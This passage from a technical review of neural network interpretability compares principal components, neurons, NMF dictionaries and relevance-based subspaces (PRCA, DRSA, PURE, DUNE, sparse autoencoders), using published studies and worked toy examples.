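They prefer this to activation maximisation because maximising makes it harder to isolate the effect of one direction. Suppose the target scores 5 on the first component and 0, the average, on two others. One patch scores (9, 8, −7) and another scores (5, 1, 0). Activation maximisation would favour the first patch for its 9, but that patch is also extreme on the other two components, so a viewer could not tell which of the three the picture was meant to show. The new method picks the second patch because its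 distance from the target is 1, compared with 11.4 for the first.

The patches are also natural images, and experiments by Borowski and colleagues suggest that people learn more from these than from synthetic ones. But a point with one extreme score and average scores on everything else may have no real patch near it. The closest patch would then differ from the target in many other ways, so printing the distance under each patch would help.

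### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

The layer fc1, called fc6 in earlier sections, has 4,096 neurons. Dey and colleagues needed either the first 42 principal components (about 1%) or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance (68%) to account for 80% of the variance in the layer's activations. They use the share of variance as one measure of completeness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does.

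The first 42 principal components were certain to contain at least as much of the variance as any 42 neurons, because PCA chooses the orthogonal directions that contain the most variance. The size of the gap is more informative. If the neurons were uncorrelated, they would themselves be the principal components, and there would be no gap. So the neurons in fc1 must be strongly correlated, which supports the claim that the layer represents things by combinations of neurons.

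The figure of 2,782 exaggerates the gap, though. The measure adds up the variance of each neuron and ignores how well that neuron predicts the others. In the pepper example with one red and one green pepper, each neuron has half of the variance, so one neuron explains 50% by this measure. But h₂ always equals 4 − h₁, so either activation determines the other. A fairer measure would count the neurons needed to predict 80% of the variance in the whole layer. With a linear formula, that number cannot be below 42, but it could be far below 2,782.

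Some of this variance may not affect later layers, because Dey and colleagues recorded the activations before the function that turns negative values into zero. Activations of −20 and −1 differ a lot, but the next layer receives zero for both.

### Removing components and neurons

The stronger evidence comes from a test of what the network uses. Dey and colleagues removed a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the highest variance, and measured how accurately AlexNet classified the ImageNet validation images. They then did the same with neurons. For most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons did.

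PCA uses neither the labels nor the weights of later layers, so this result was not guaranteed. In the pepper example with some variation within each facet, the first component has 94% of the variance, yet setting every pepper's score on it to the average leaves all four outputs unchanged. Setting h₁ to its average instead changes the outputs from 3 and 5 to 2 and 2 for the red peppers, and from 3 and 5 to 5 and 7 for the green ones. If AlexNet as a whole worked like this unit, removing its top components would have done little harm. However, AlexNet has a thousand classes, and a colour difference irrelevant to "bell pepper" may matter for telling a lemon from an orange.

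The test still favours the components, because removing one changes the activations far more than removing one neuron, and larger changes tend to reduce accuracy more. In fc1, the first 42 components average 1.9% of the variance each, while each of the 2,782 neurons has about 0.03%. One could test whether high-variance components are especially important relative to their variance by removing the same share of the variance each time, say 10%, and comparing the loss of accuracy.

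This objection matters less if the aim is to save effort. Someone who has time to study only 40 directions in a layer will probably cover more of what AlexNet relies on by choosing components over neurons. But the result does not show whether that person will understand what they see.

### Telling ordered series from shuffled ones

To test that, Dey and colleagues recruited 22 people. For each component or neuron, participants saw its series twice, once in order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right.

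On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer (conv2) and in the first two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2).

Dey and colleagues reason that people who cannot tell an ordered series from a random one cannot be interpreting the ordered one. That seems right, but people can recognise an ordered series without knowing what the component represents. If a series ran from dogs on grass to boats on water, the object, the background and the main colour would all change together. People could see that the series was in order without being able to tell which change the component tracks, or whether it tracks all three. The early components may be especially prone to this, because a direction that combines several correlated changes can have more variance than any one of them.

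A stricter test would ask some participants to describe a series in words and others to use that description to order new patches. If the description were only "from dogs to boats", a patch showing a dog on water would test whether the animal or the background matters.

The way the method chooses patches may also put neurons at a disadvantage. The distance between a patch and the target depends on all 4,096 dimensions of fc1. A typical neuron accounts for so little of the variance that moving the target along its axis hardly changes which patches are closest. Nearly the same patches could then appear at both ends of the series, which would look shuffled even if the neuron responded to something as clear as fur. The highest-variance neurons account for more than the average 0.03%, but they probably still have this problem, and fc1 is one of the layers where neurons did worst relative to principal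 components. Choosing patches by the neuron's own activation would avoid the problem, although other properties of the patches would then vary more freely.

### Neurons and random directions

Even if components are better than neurons, neurons could still be better than most other directions. As mentioned in the first section, Szegedy and co-workers disagree with Bau, Zhou and co-workers about this. The disagreement comes partly from experiments on AlexNet, and the two groups measured meaning differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and co-workers visually compared the top images for random directions with those for single neurons.

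Bau, Zhou and co-workers later used labelled concepts instead, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They counted how many different concepts matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. When they rotated the axes of the activation space at random, the count fell by 80%. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer, so the drop must come from the choice of axes.

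This result is consistent with Dey and colleagues' findings, since principal components are not random directions, but it is evidence against treating neurons as arbitrary axes. The count also measures whether a direction matches a concept that a person has labelled, which the shuffled series cannot measure. Applying the same count to AlexNet's principal components would test more directly whether they are easier to interpret than neurons.

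### Learned dictionaries in place of components

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which compared neurons with learned dictionaries. A learned dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate a layer's activations. The researchers used NMF to learn the directions, which they call dictionary elements.

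They chose 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over many layers. For every neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to find ten elements in the layer's activations for those images. They then paired the neuron with the element that was most often the strongest.

Participants then did the two-photograph task from the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, with photographs as the reference images. Half saw images chosen according to the neurons' activations, and the other half saw images chosen according to the elements. Each person judged 40 neurons or 40 elements.

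In the first experiment, participants could again solve some trials by elimination, using only the weakly activating images. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, or closely related labels. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
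|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched labels | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched labels | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Matching the labels nearly doubled the elements' advantage in ResNet50, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so elimination doesn't seem to explain that advantage, though Colin and colleagues think their matching only partly solved the problem. People also found elements easier to recognise in deeper layers, but there was no such reliable trend for neurons.

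Colin and colleagues checked whether the networks used the recognisable elements by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the class output. By this measure, the elements mattered as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

The choice of directions also affected how the networks compared, which is another reason to distrust rankings based on neurons alone. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when measured by neurons, but ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead when measured by dictionary elements. ResNet50's elements were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which fits the idea that superposition makes ResNet50's neurons harder to interpret.

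The result is also roughly what we would expect if many neurons have several facets, since the neuron group may often have seen several facets mixed together while the other group saw only one. The experiment therefore suggests that separating the facets helps people, which the studies of diverse synthetic images had left open. But it compares a whole neuron with what may be one part of its behaviour, and a full description of the neuron would also need the other facets.

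The study supports Dey and colleagues' claim that neurons are often a poor choice of axes, but it did not test principal components and so gives them no direct support. NMF directions can overlap and can only add to an activation, whereas principal components lie at right angles and have two opposite ends. The study also suggests that NMF failed on the Gabor filters more because of how Dey and colleagues produced the images than because of NMF itself.

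### PCA against NMF

Two other papers compare PCA and NMF directly. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced the activations in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 with approximations built from 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA changed the network's predictions least, and NMF changed them almost as little. They also showed people an image with one concept highlighted, then asked them to pick which of five candidate concepts it matched and to name each candidate in one or two words. Overall, Zhang and colleagues found the NMF concepts the most interpretable.

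Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, found a similar trade-off in the last hidden layer of ResNet50. PCA reconstructed the activations slightly better than NMF, with a relative error of 0.54 compared with 0.57. But when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the images for a class, PCA's directions changed much more, with an instability score of 0.38 compared with 0.14 for NMF. They also point out that PCA can miss what all the images share, such as the head if every photograph of a dog shows it, because it adds nothing to the variance.

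That last problem is less serious for Dey and colleagues, because they fitted PCA to images from all the classes together, and only a minority of those show dogs' heads. The instability may also be smaller, because their sample is much larger. But a small advantage in reconstruction is a weak reason to prefer PCA if the aim is to give people directions they can recognise.

Results from more recent benchmarks are also mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a network's behaviour. It has done better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating information inside a network, but it generally does worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples.

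## Where principal components mislead, and a repair

Suppose a unit has ten facets, all equally common, and each facet activates a different unit in the layer below with a strength of 4. The facets are then all equally far apart, and PCA gives nine components with a variance of 1.6 each. A flat plot shows only two components, so it captures at most 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%. With k such facets the share is 2/(k − 1), so a flat plot shows three facets perfectly but captures a smaller share of the variance with each facet added.

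Many plots capture the same 22%, so the choice between them is arbitrary. One separates the first two facets and puts the other eight on top of each other. Another spaces all ten evenly around a ring, in any order. On the ring, opposite facets are about three times as far apart as neighbours, although the real distances are all the same. In real data, slight differences in how common or how strong the facets are would determine which plot appears. Keeping more components avoids the problem. Nguyen and colleagues kept 50 before applying t-SNE to the grocery store images, which is more than enough for ten facets.

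### Waves in data that have none

PCA can produce a similar artefact, showing waves in data that contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) discusses these phantom oscillations, which Shinn described in 2023. Noise, smooth change over time or space, and small shifts between observations can each cause them. Each component typically shows a wave of a different frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance.

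Four points are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a path runs from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), with each step along a new axis. Each point is further from the start than the one before. The first component explains 68% of the variance, and its scores rise steadily: −0.85, −0.35, 0.35 and 0.85. The second explains 20%, with scores of 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 and 0.35. Someone looking only at the second component would think the path had returned to its starting point.

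In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties of the data, and that the result may not match the most intuitive explanation.

Kitouni and colleagues had to consider this because they had found a helix. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learns a list of activations, called an embedding, for each number. The embeddings of successive neutron numbers formed the helix when plotted on the first three principal components.

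They give two reasons to think that such structure is real. First, some of the patterns, such as a split between even and odd numbers, do not look like phantom waves. Second, a relatively small number of components is enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. They tested this by keeping a layer's first k components, setting the scores on the others to zero, converting the result back into activations and running the rest of the network.

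This test shows that the leading components together hold information the network uses, but it does not show that the waves mean anything. In the four-point example, the first two components hold 88% of the variance and are enough to tell all the points apart. A network could perform well using only those two scores even though the return to the start is an artefact.

Kitouni and colleagues got better evidence by changing the helix itself. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it made the downward curves in the predictions sharper. They link these effects to two terms in the formula physicists use for binding energy.

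### Large variance and little use

Kitouni and colleagues suggest that a few components are enough in most networks, to varying degrees. But the same kind of test gave the opposite result for GPT-2, a small language model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3 of the model's 12 blocks of layers (counting from zero). The table shows the effect of keeping only the leading components in blocks 3 to 8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

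| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even losing the last thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity.

Salfati proposes that the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added a little noise along each of the 768 directions and found about the same effect for all of them. But if sensitivity is about the same for every direction, the product is about as concentrated as the variance, so the formula does not explain why directions with little variance matter so much.

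Results for another language model, Pythia-160M, suggest a different explanation. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first component explains up to 93% of the variance in the model's middle layers, but only 4–5% in untrained copies. The share is 64% just before the model's final normalisation, which brings each word's activations to a similar scale, and 6% just after it. A few words with enormous activations therefore probably account for most of the variance, and the first component would mainly separate those words from the rest. If GPT-2 is similar, keeping only its leading components would remove most of the differences between ordinary words.

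This is consistent with the AlexNet study, in which removing the components with the most variance usually did more harm than removing neurons. The leading components may be necessary but not sufficient.

### Simplified models on new data

A few components may reproduce a network's behaviour only on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer's attention layer, each position in the text has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. A position takes its information mainly from the positions whose keys best match its query.

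Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- They projected the queries and keys onto a few leading directions, using singular value decomposition, which works like PCA but without centring the data first.
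- They grouped the queries and keys with k-means and replaced each one with the nearest centre.
- They made each position attend only to its single best match.

The first two simplifications depend on data, in this case 1,000 training sequences. A simplified network with only four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at depths of 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

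Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore underestimate the original. The third simplification, which doesn't depend on data, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would lead them to overestimate the original there.

To see whether this also happens in a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character of Java code. Each layer had four attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel, and they simplified one head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on such words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. There was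 no visible gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The sample may lack inputs that would reveal an important direction, in which case adding such inputs could help. Or the sample may include them, but the direction may account for so little variance that the analysis drops it. In the bracket network, the leading directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. Such features are often enough for familiar sequences.

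Both causes could hide a facet. If one of the ten facets in the opening example appeared in only 1% of the photographs, it would account for about 1% of the variance, so an analyst who kept 95% of the variance might still lose it. These experiments used small networks and no images, though, so they don't show how often this happens in an image classifier.

### Components of a diffusion model's concepts

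A component can also help reconstruct activations without meaning anything to a person. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 images for each of 188 concepts, such as "a painter", and recorded the denoising network's activations at different steps. They then fitted 50 components per concept and generated new images using only those components.

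With PCA, the new images resembled the originals about as well as with k-means and slightly better than with NMF. Their average CLIP similarity was 83.0 for PCA, 82.5 for k-means and 80.0 for NMF. But when Chefer and colleagues removed the top five principal components one at a time for four of the concepts, most removals made no coherent change across the images.

This evidence is limited because the researchers judged the images by eye and were comparing PCA with their own method. We would still expect this result if a concept has many facets of similar size, since each component would then be an arbitrary mixture of those facets.

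Conceptor represents a concept as a weighted sum of words from the model's vocabulary. It scored 86.2 on the same measure, and its components are easier to name. For "crane", one of the words was "stork". Lowering the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine in the picture, so the model seems to use both meanings of "crane" even when it draws only one object. PCA components have no labels that could suggest this interpretation.

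### Features of the activations or of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue more generally that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation, whether by PCA, sparse autoencoders or single neurons, will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the model are the ones its own computations use.

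One reason is that activations reflect patterns in the data. Suppose that all the inputs to a network lie on a complicated curve in the plane, but the network processes the two coordinates separately. The curve will still be visible in the activations, and an analyst may think it important. The clusters of bell peppers in different surroundings may be an example.

Another reason is that computation produces by-products. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine ten units that together approximate x², where the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. A version with four units can be exact for whole numbers from −2 to 2. The units compute max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), and the output adds them with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. For x = 2, the activations are (2, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 2 + 2 = 4.

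Over these five inputs, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance and tracks x. It puts −2 and 2 at opposite ends, although the output is 4 for both. Moving along it doesn't change the output. The second component explains 24% of the variance and does affect the output, but it points 32 degrees away from the output's weights.

A third problem is that activations alone don't show how the network divides up what it represents. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A sparse autoencoder with four directions would learn one for each combination, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. If the four kinds lie at the corners of a square and are equally common, PCA finds the right plane, but it can't identify the colour and shape axes because the variance is the same in every direction within that plane.

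### Replies to the argument

One of several objections in the comments on the post was that researchers can test a direction after finding it, by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Another participant replied that it is hard to know what change to expect, and that a direction merely close to the right one would also pass. For the x² units, for example, the test would correctly reject the first component and accept the second, but it would not show that a better direction exists.

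Another commenter argued that how the network divides things matters less than whether people can understand the description. If we know that a network represents "red" and "square", it may not matter much whether it uses one direction for red squares or separate directions for colour and shape. The reply was that much the same argument would justify using single neurons, which represent the activations without any error. The whole purpose of decomposing the activations is to work out which combinations later layers use.

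This reply is convincing if the aim is to explain the network's computation. It is less convincing if the aim is only to list possible facets to test, because a description in understandable terms is a better starting point than 4,096 neurons. A third commenter made a similar point: a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, so they are a good place to start. The response on the paper's behalf was that the argument is not conclusive, which is why the title says "may be".

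The most constructive comment pointed out that, in the x² example, PCA on the gradients of the output finds the direction that the output uses, which PCA on the activations misses. In the version with four units, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, so the direction is obvious. This result is consistent with Chughtai and Bushnaq's recommendation to use information about the weights of later layers, because gradients depend on those weights.

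### Choosing directions by relevance

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) had already combined activations with the network's response to them. Its method looks for directions that are highly relevant to a prediction instead of directions with high variance. PURE, described in the next section, also uses attributions, but to split a single unit.

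For each image, let a be the list of activations in a layer, and let c list how strongly the output responds to each activation. In the simplest version, c is the gradient. Chormai and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer according to their contributions. Each entry of c is then a unit's share of the score divided by that unit's activation.

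The relevance of a direction u is the score of a on u times the score of c on u. It is high only if the image has a strong activation along u and the output responds to it. For several directions at right angles, which form the columns of a matrix U, the relevances add up:

R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the U that maximises the average of R over a set of images. The columns of U are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ, so PRCA is about as easy to compute as PCA. If c equals a, PRCA becomes PCA without centring.

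In the made-up pepper unit, red peppers produce the activations (4, 0) and green ones produce (0, 4). The output is the sum of the activations, so c is (1, 1) for both. The average of acᵀ + caᵀ then has 4 in every entry, and its leading eigenvector runs along (1, 1). The relevance along this direction is 4 for every photograph, which is the whole output. PCA's first component instead runs along (1, −1), where the relevance is zero.

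PRCA does not always find exactly the direction that the output uses. For the x² units, it finds a direction 22.5 degrees away, halfway between the output's weights and the average activation. PCA's first component is much further off, at 90 degrees.

PRCA therefore finds what drives the pepper unit, but gives red and green peppers the same score. To separate them, Chormai and colleagues use disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA). It divides the activation space into K subspaces at right angles to each other and maximises

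M₀.₅ over subspaces k of [ M₂ over images n of max(0, R(k, n)) ]

Here R(k, n) is the relevance of subspace k for image n. Mₚ is an average computed by raising each number to the power p, taking the mean, and then taking the pth root. M₂ gives extra weight to the images for which a subspace is most relevant. M₀.₅ is low if any subspace has little relevance, so it favours dividing relevance evenly among the subspaces.

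In the pepper example, if the directions are the two original units, their relevances are 4 and 0 for a red pepper, and 0 and 4 for a green one. M₂ is 2.83 for each direction, so the objective is also 2.83. If the directions are PRCA's and the one at right angles to it, M₂ is 4 for the first and 0 for the second, and the objective is only 1. DRSA therefore chooses the directions that separate red peppers from green ones. Unlike PRCA, DRSA has no direct formula, so it starts from random directions and improves them step by step.

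### Basketballs and watermarks

Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the "basketball" output of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. They took activations from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images and divided a middle layer into four subspaces. For a new photograph, they computed the relevance of each subspace and passed it back to the pixels separately. An ordinary heat map shows all the evidence at once, but this method produced four heat maps, which highlighted the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball.

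These are parts of one scene, which DRSA, like the activation atlas, does not distinguish from facets.

The "carton" output comes closer to having distinct facets. VGG16 had learned to associate watermarks in Chinese characters with cartons, and one of the four DRSA subspaces captured these watermarks. If we pick one image where the output relies on a watermark and one where it doesn't, the subspace has higher relevance for the first about 91% of the time. For the best cluster from an earlier method, which groups whole heat maps, the figure was 84%.

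They then tested whether removing this subspace's contribution would correct mistakes. They added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, and the network's accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" output raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but someone has to make those images first. Because the subtraction changed the network's answers, not just the heat maps, the experiment is good evidence that the subspace describes something the network uses.

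### How much relevance helps

To compare methods more broadly, Chormai and colleagues removed small patches from photographs, starting with those an explanation marked as most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The class output falls quickly if the explanation is good, so lower scores in the table are better. The first two columns use explanations based on a single direction, and the last two use four subspaces. DSA is a version of DRSA that replaces the network's response with the activations themselves.

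| Network | PCA | PRCA | DSA | DRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, TorchVision version | 7.92 | 5.36 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| VGG16, NetDissect version | 6.45 | 4.91 | 2.80 | 2.53 |
| NFNet-F0 | 6.64 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| ResNet18, trained on places | 3.89 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

PRCA clearly beat PCA in three of the four networks. In the fourth, ResNet18, the differences were smaller than the error bars. In NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction, which scored 5.46. But the PCA here is not centred, so its first direction probably lies close to the average activation. The comparison doesn't show how the first component of ordinary, centred PCA would have done.

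Relevance made less difference when there were four subspaces. For the first VGG16, random subspaces scored 4.07, so DSA achieved about two thirds of DRSA's improvement without using the network's response. Subspaces also score better on this test when they highlight different places in a photograph, so it is better suited to separating a ball from a court than red peppers from green ones, which may never appear together. Chormai and colleagues tested on new photographs, but these came from the same datasets, so the results do not address the problem that Friedman and colleagues found with unfamiliar inputs.

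In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, a follow-up from the same group, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to imitate a large one on a few classes by matching the large network's most relevant directions. They choose directions that help separate the predicted class from the runner-up, rather than directions that raise a single output. This should help with similar classes, such as the hartebeest and the impala.

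Replacing PRCA with PCA lowered the small network's accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points on five tasks and raised it by 2 points on the sixth, recognising breeds of cat. Even random directions lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. The difference between PRCA and PCA may be small partly because this version of PRCA also gives some weight to the variance of the activations, which makes it more like PCA. It also keeps as many directions as the small network has dimensions in that layer, rather than just one. With that many directions, PCA probably includes most of the relevant ones too, so choosing by relevance should help most when a person has time to inspect only a few.

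## Splitting a unit before visualising it: PURE, DUNE and sparse autoencoders

The two facets of the made-up pepper unit activate it through different inputs, red peppers through h₁ and green peppers through h₂. If the facets of real units also act through different inputs, an analyst can tell them apart by checking which inputs drove the unit on each photograph. The analyst can then split the unit into one part per facet and describe or draw each part.

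*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (Laura O'Mahony and co-workers, 2023) clusters a unit's top 100 images by the activations of its whole layer rather than by what drives the unit. Each cluster gives a direction in activation space that should stand for one of the unit's concepts. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier clustered a hidden unit's top images in much the same way to choose starting images for their optimiser.

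### Clustering by what drives the unit

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, cluster attributions from the layer below instead. The method has four steps.

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, compute an attribution score for every unit i in the layer below: Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂(unit)/∂Aᵢ. This is the product of activation and gradient that Hamblin and colleagues mapped.
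3. Divide the 100 lists of scores into clusters with k-means, usually two.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. To find out which virtual neuron a new image activates, compute its scores and pick the nearest cluster centre.

PURE adds a label to each activation, such as "boar" or "lipstick" for a unit that responds to both, without changing the network.

The advantage over clustering activations is clearest for a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top photographs also contain aeroplanes and others contain boats. The aeroplanes and boats activate other units in the same layer, so the photographs' activations differ greatly when compared across the whole layer.

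Suppose the layer has one unit for vegetation on the horizon, one for boats and one for aeroplanes. A photograph with a boat gives activations of (4, 5, 0) and one with an aeroplane gives (4, 0, 5). The two points are 7.1 apart, although the vegetation unit has the same activation for both. Suppose also that the layer below has units for plants, skylines, hulls and wings, and that the vegetation unit adds up the first two and gives the others zero weight. Its attribution scores are (2, 2, 0, 0) for both photographs, so the distance between them is zero. In a real network the weights for hulls and wings would rarely be exactly zero, so PURE reduces the effect of the boat and aeroplane on the distance without removing it.

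Clustering by activations also went wrong when many of the top images came from one class. For one unit, the custard apples formed one cluster and the remaining images formed the other. PURE had similar trouble with two units whose top images included many lacewings or many buckeyes.

PURE uses scores from only one layer back. If a single unit in that layer drives the unit under study, and that single unit responds to both cats and cars, the scores are the same for both and PURE cannot separate them. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering over several layers as future work.

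### PURE in three ResNets

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the last hidden layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They cropped each top image to the region relevant to the unit, ran the crops through CLIP and measured the distances between the resulting embeddings. In a good split, crops are close together within a cluster and far apart between clusters.

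By this measure, PURE separated the images better than clustering by activations did in all three networks, with any number of clusters from two to five. It did almost as well as clustering crops of the relevant regions with DINOv2, another large vision model, even though PURE used the full photographs. Pairs of images that CLIP rated as similar also tended to have similar PURE scores, and this agreement was significantly weaker for activations.

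Some units mix concepts that look separate by any standard. One unit responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. At least one unit seemed to have three facets, which two clusters could not separate. But splitting a unit in two made a large difference for only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units, and the distance between clusters often shrank as the number of clusters grew. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most units in this layer are fairly monosemantic.

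### DUNE: dividing the weights

A virtual neuron has no weights of its own, so an optimiser cannot maximise it directly. In *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with DUNE, which divides a unit's incoming weights among several subunits.

1. Collect the inputs that activate the unit most, counting each position in an image separately.
2. For each one, compute the contribution vector c = W ⊙ q, the entry-by-entry product of the unit's incoming weights, W, and the activations in the layer below, q. The entries of c add up to the unit's activation, apart from a constant (the bias) and before any nonlinear function.
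3. Rescale every vector to length one, so that the clusters depend on which inputs drove the unit and not on how strongly.
4. Cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed groups and leaves doubtful points out.
5. Average the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to it, and rescale the average to length one.
6. Use these averages to decide which subunit gets each incoming weight.

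The last step compares the absolute values of the clusters' averages for each input, using a margin ρ between 0.05 and 1. If one cluster's value, multiplied by ρ, is still larger than every other cluster's, its subunit gets the whole weight for that input. If several clusters win together, their subunits share the weight equally. If there is no clear winner, all the subunits share it. For each unit, DUNE picks the ρ that best makes each subunit respond to its own cluster and not to the others.

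A made-up unit for cats and cars has three inputs: fur, chrome and round spots, which may be eyes or headlights. Its weights are (2, 1, 1) and its bias is −2.

| | Fur | Chrome | Round spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for a cat | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Contributions for a cat | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Activations for a car | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Contributions for a car | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Weights of the cat subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
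| Weights of the car subunit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original unit's output is 8 − 2 = 6 for both photographs. After rescaling, the contributions are (0.95, 0, 0.32) for cats and (0, 0.95, 0.32) for cars. With ρ = 0.5, the cat subunit gets the whole fur weight, because 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.47 is greater than 0, and the car subunit gets the whole chrome weight for the same reason. They share the round spots weight, because 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 is less than 0.32. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights, which gives −1 to each. For the cat photograph, the cat subunit's output is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6 and the car subunit's is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. For the car photograph, these outputs are swapped. The two outputs always add up to the original unit's.

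That exact sum is useful because putting the subunits into the network leaves its predictions unchanged, but it isn't evidence that the split is right. If DUNE had given fur to the car subunit and chrome to the cat subunit, the outputs would still add up to 6. They would also add up to 6 if the weights had been divided at random.

Subunits with their own weights should also help with visualisation. For the pepper unit, whose output is h₁ + h₂, DUNE would create one subunit with weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). Under the same distance limit as before, maximising the first subunit leads to (4, 0), a real red pepper rather than a blend. The optimisation no longer has to start from a red pepper. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate their subunits with photographs, so it is still unclear whether this works as well for real units.

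When HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE leaves the unit whole. HDBSCAN sets the number of clusters, but the analyst chooses how many inputs to collect and the minimum cluster size. In the last layer of a DINOv2 network, DUNE produced an average of about four subunits per neuron from the top 60,000 inputs and eight from the top 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to 11. Bağcı and colleagues used these settings to match the number of features in the methods they compared, so the averages do not show how many concepts a typical neuron has.

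### How sparse autoencoders separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a whole layer at once, using many more directions than the layer has neurons. Its encoder turns the layer's activations a into a longer list of non-negative feature activations f. Its decoder then tries to rebuild a as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

In the basic version, training minimises

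‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

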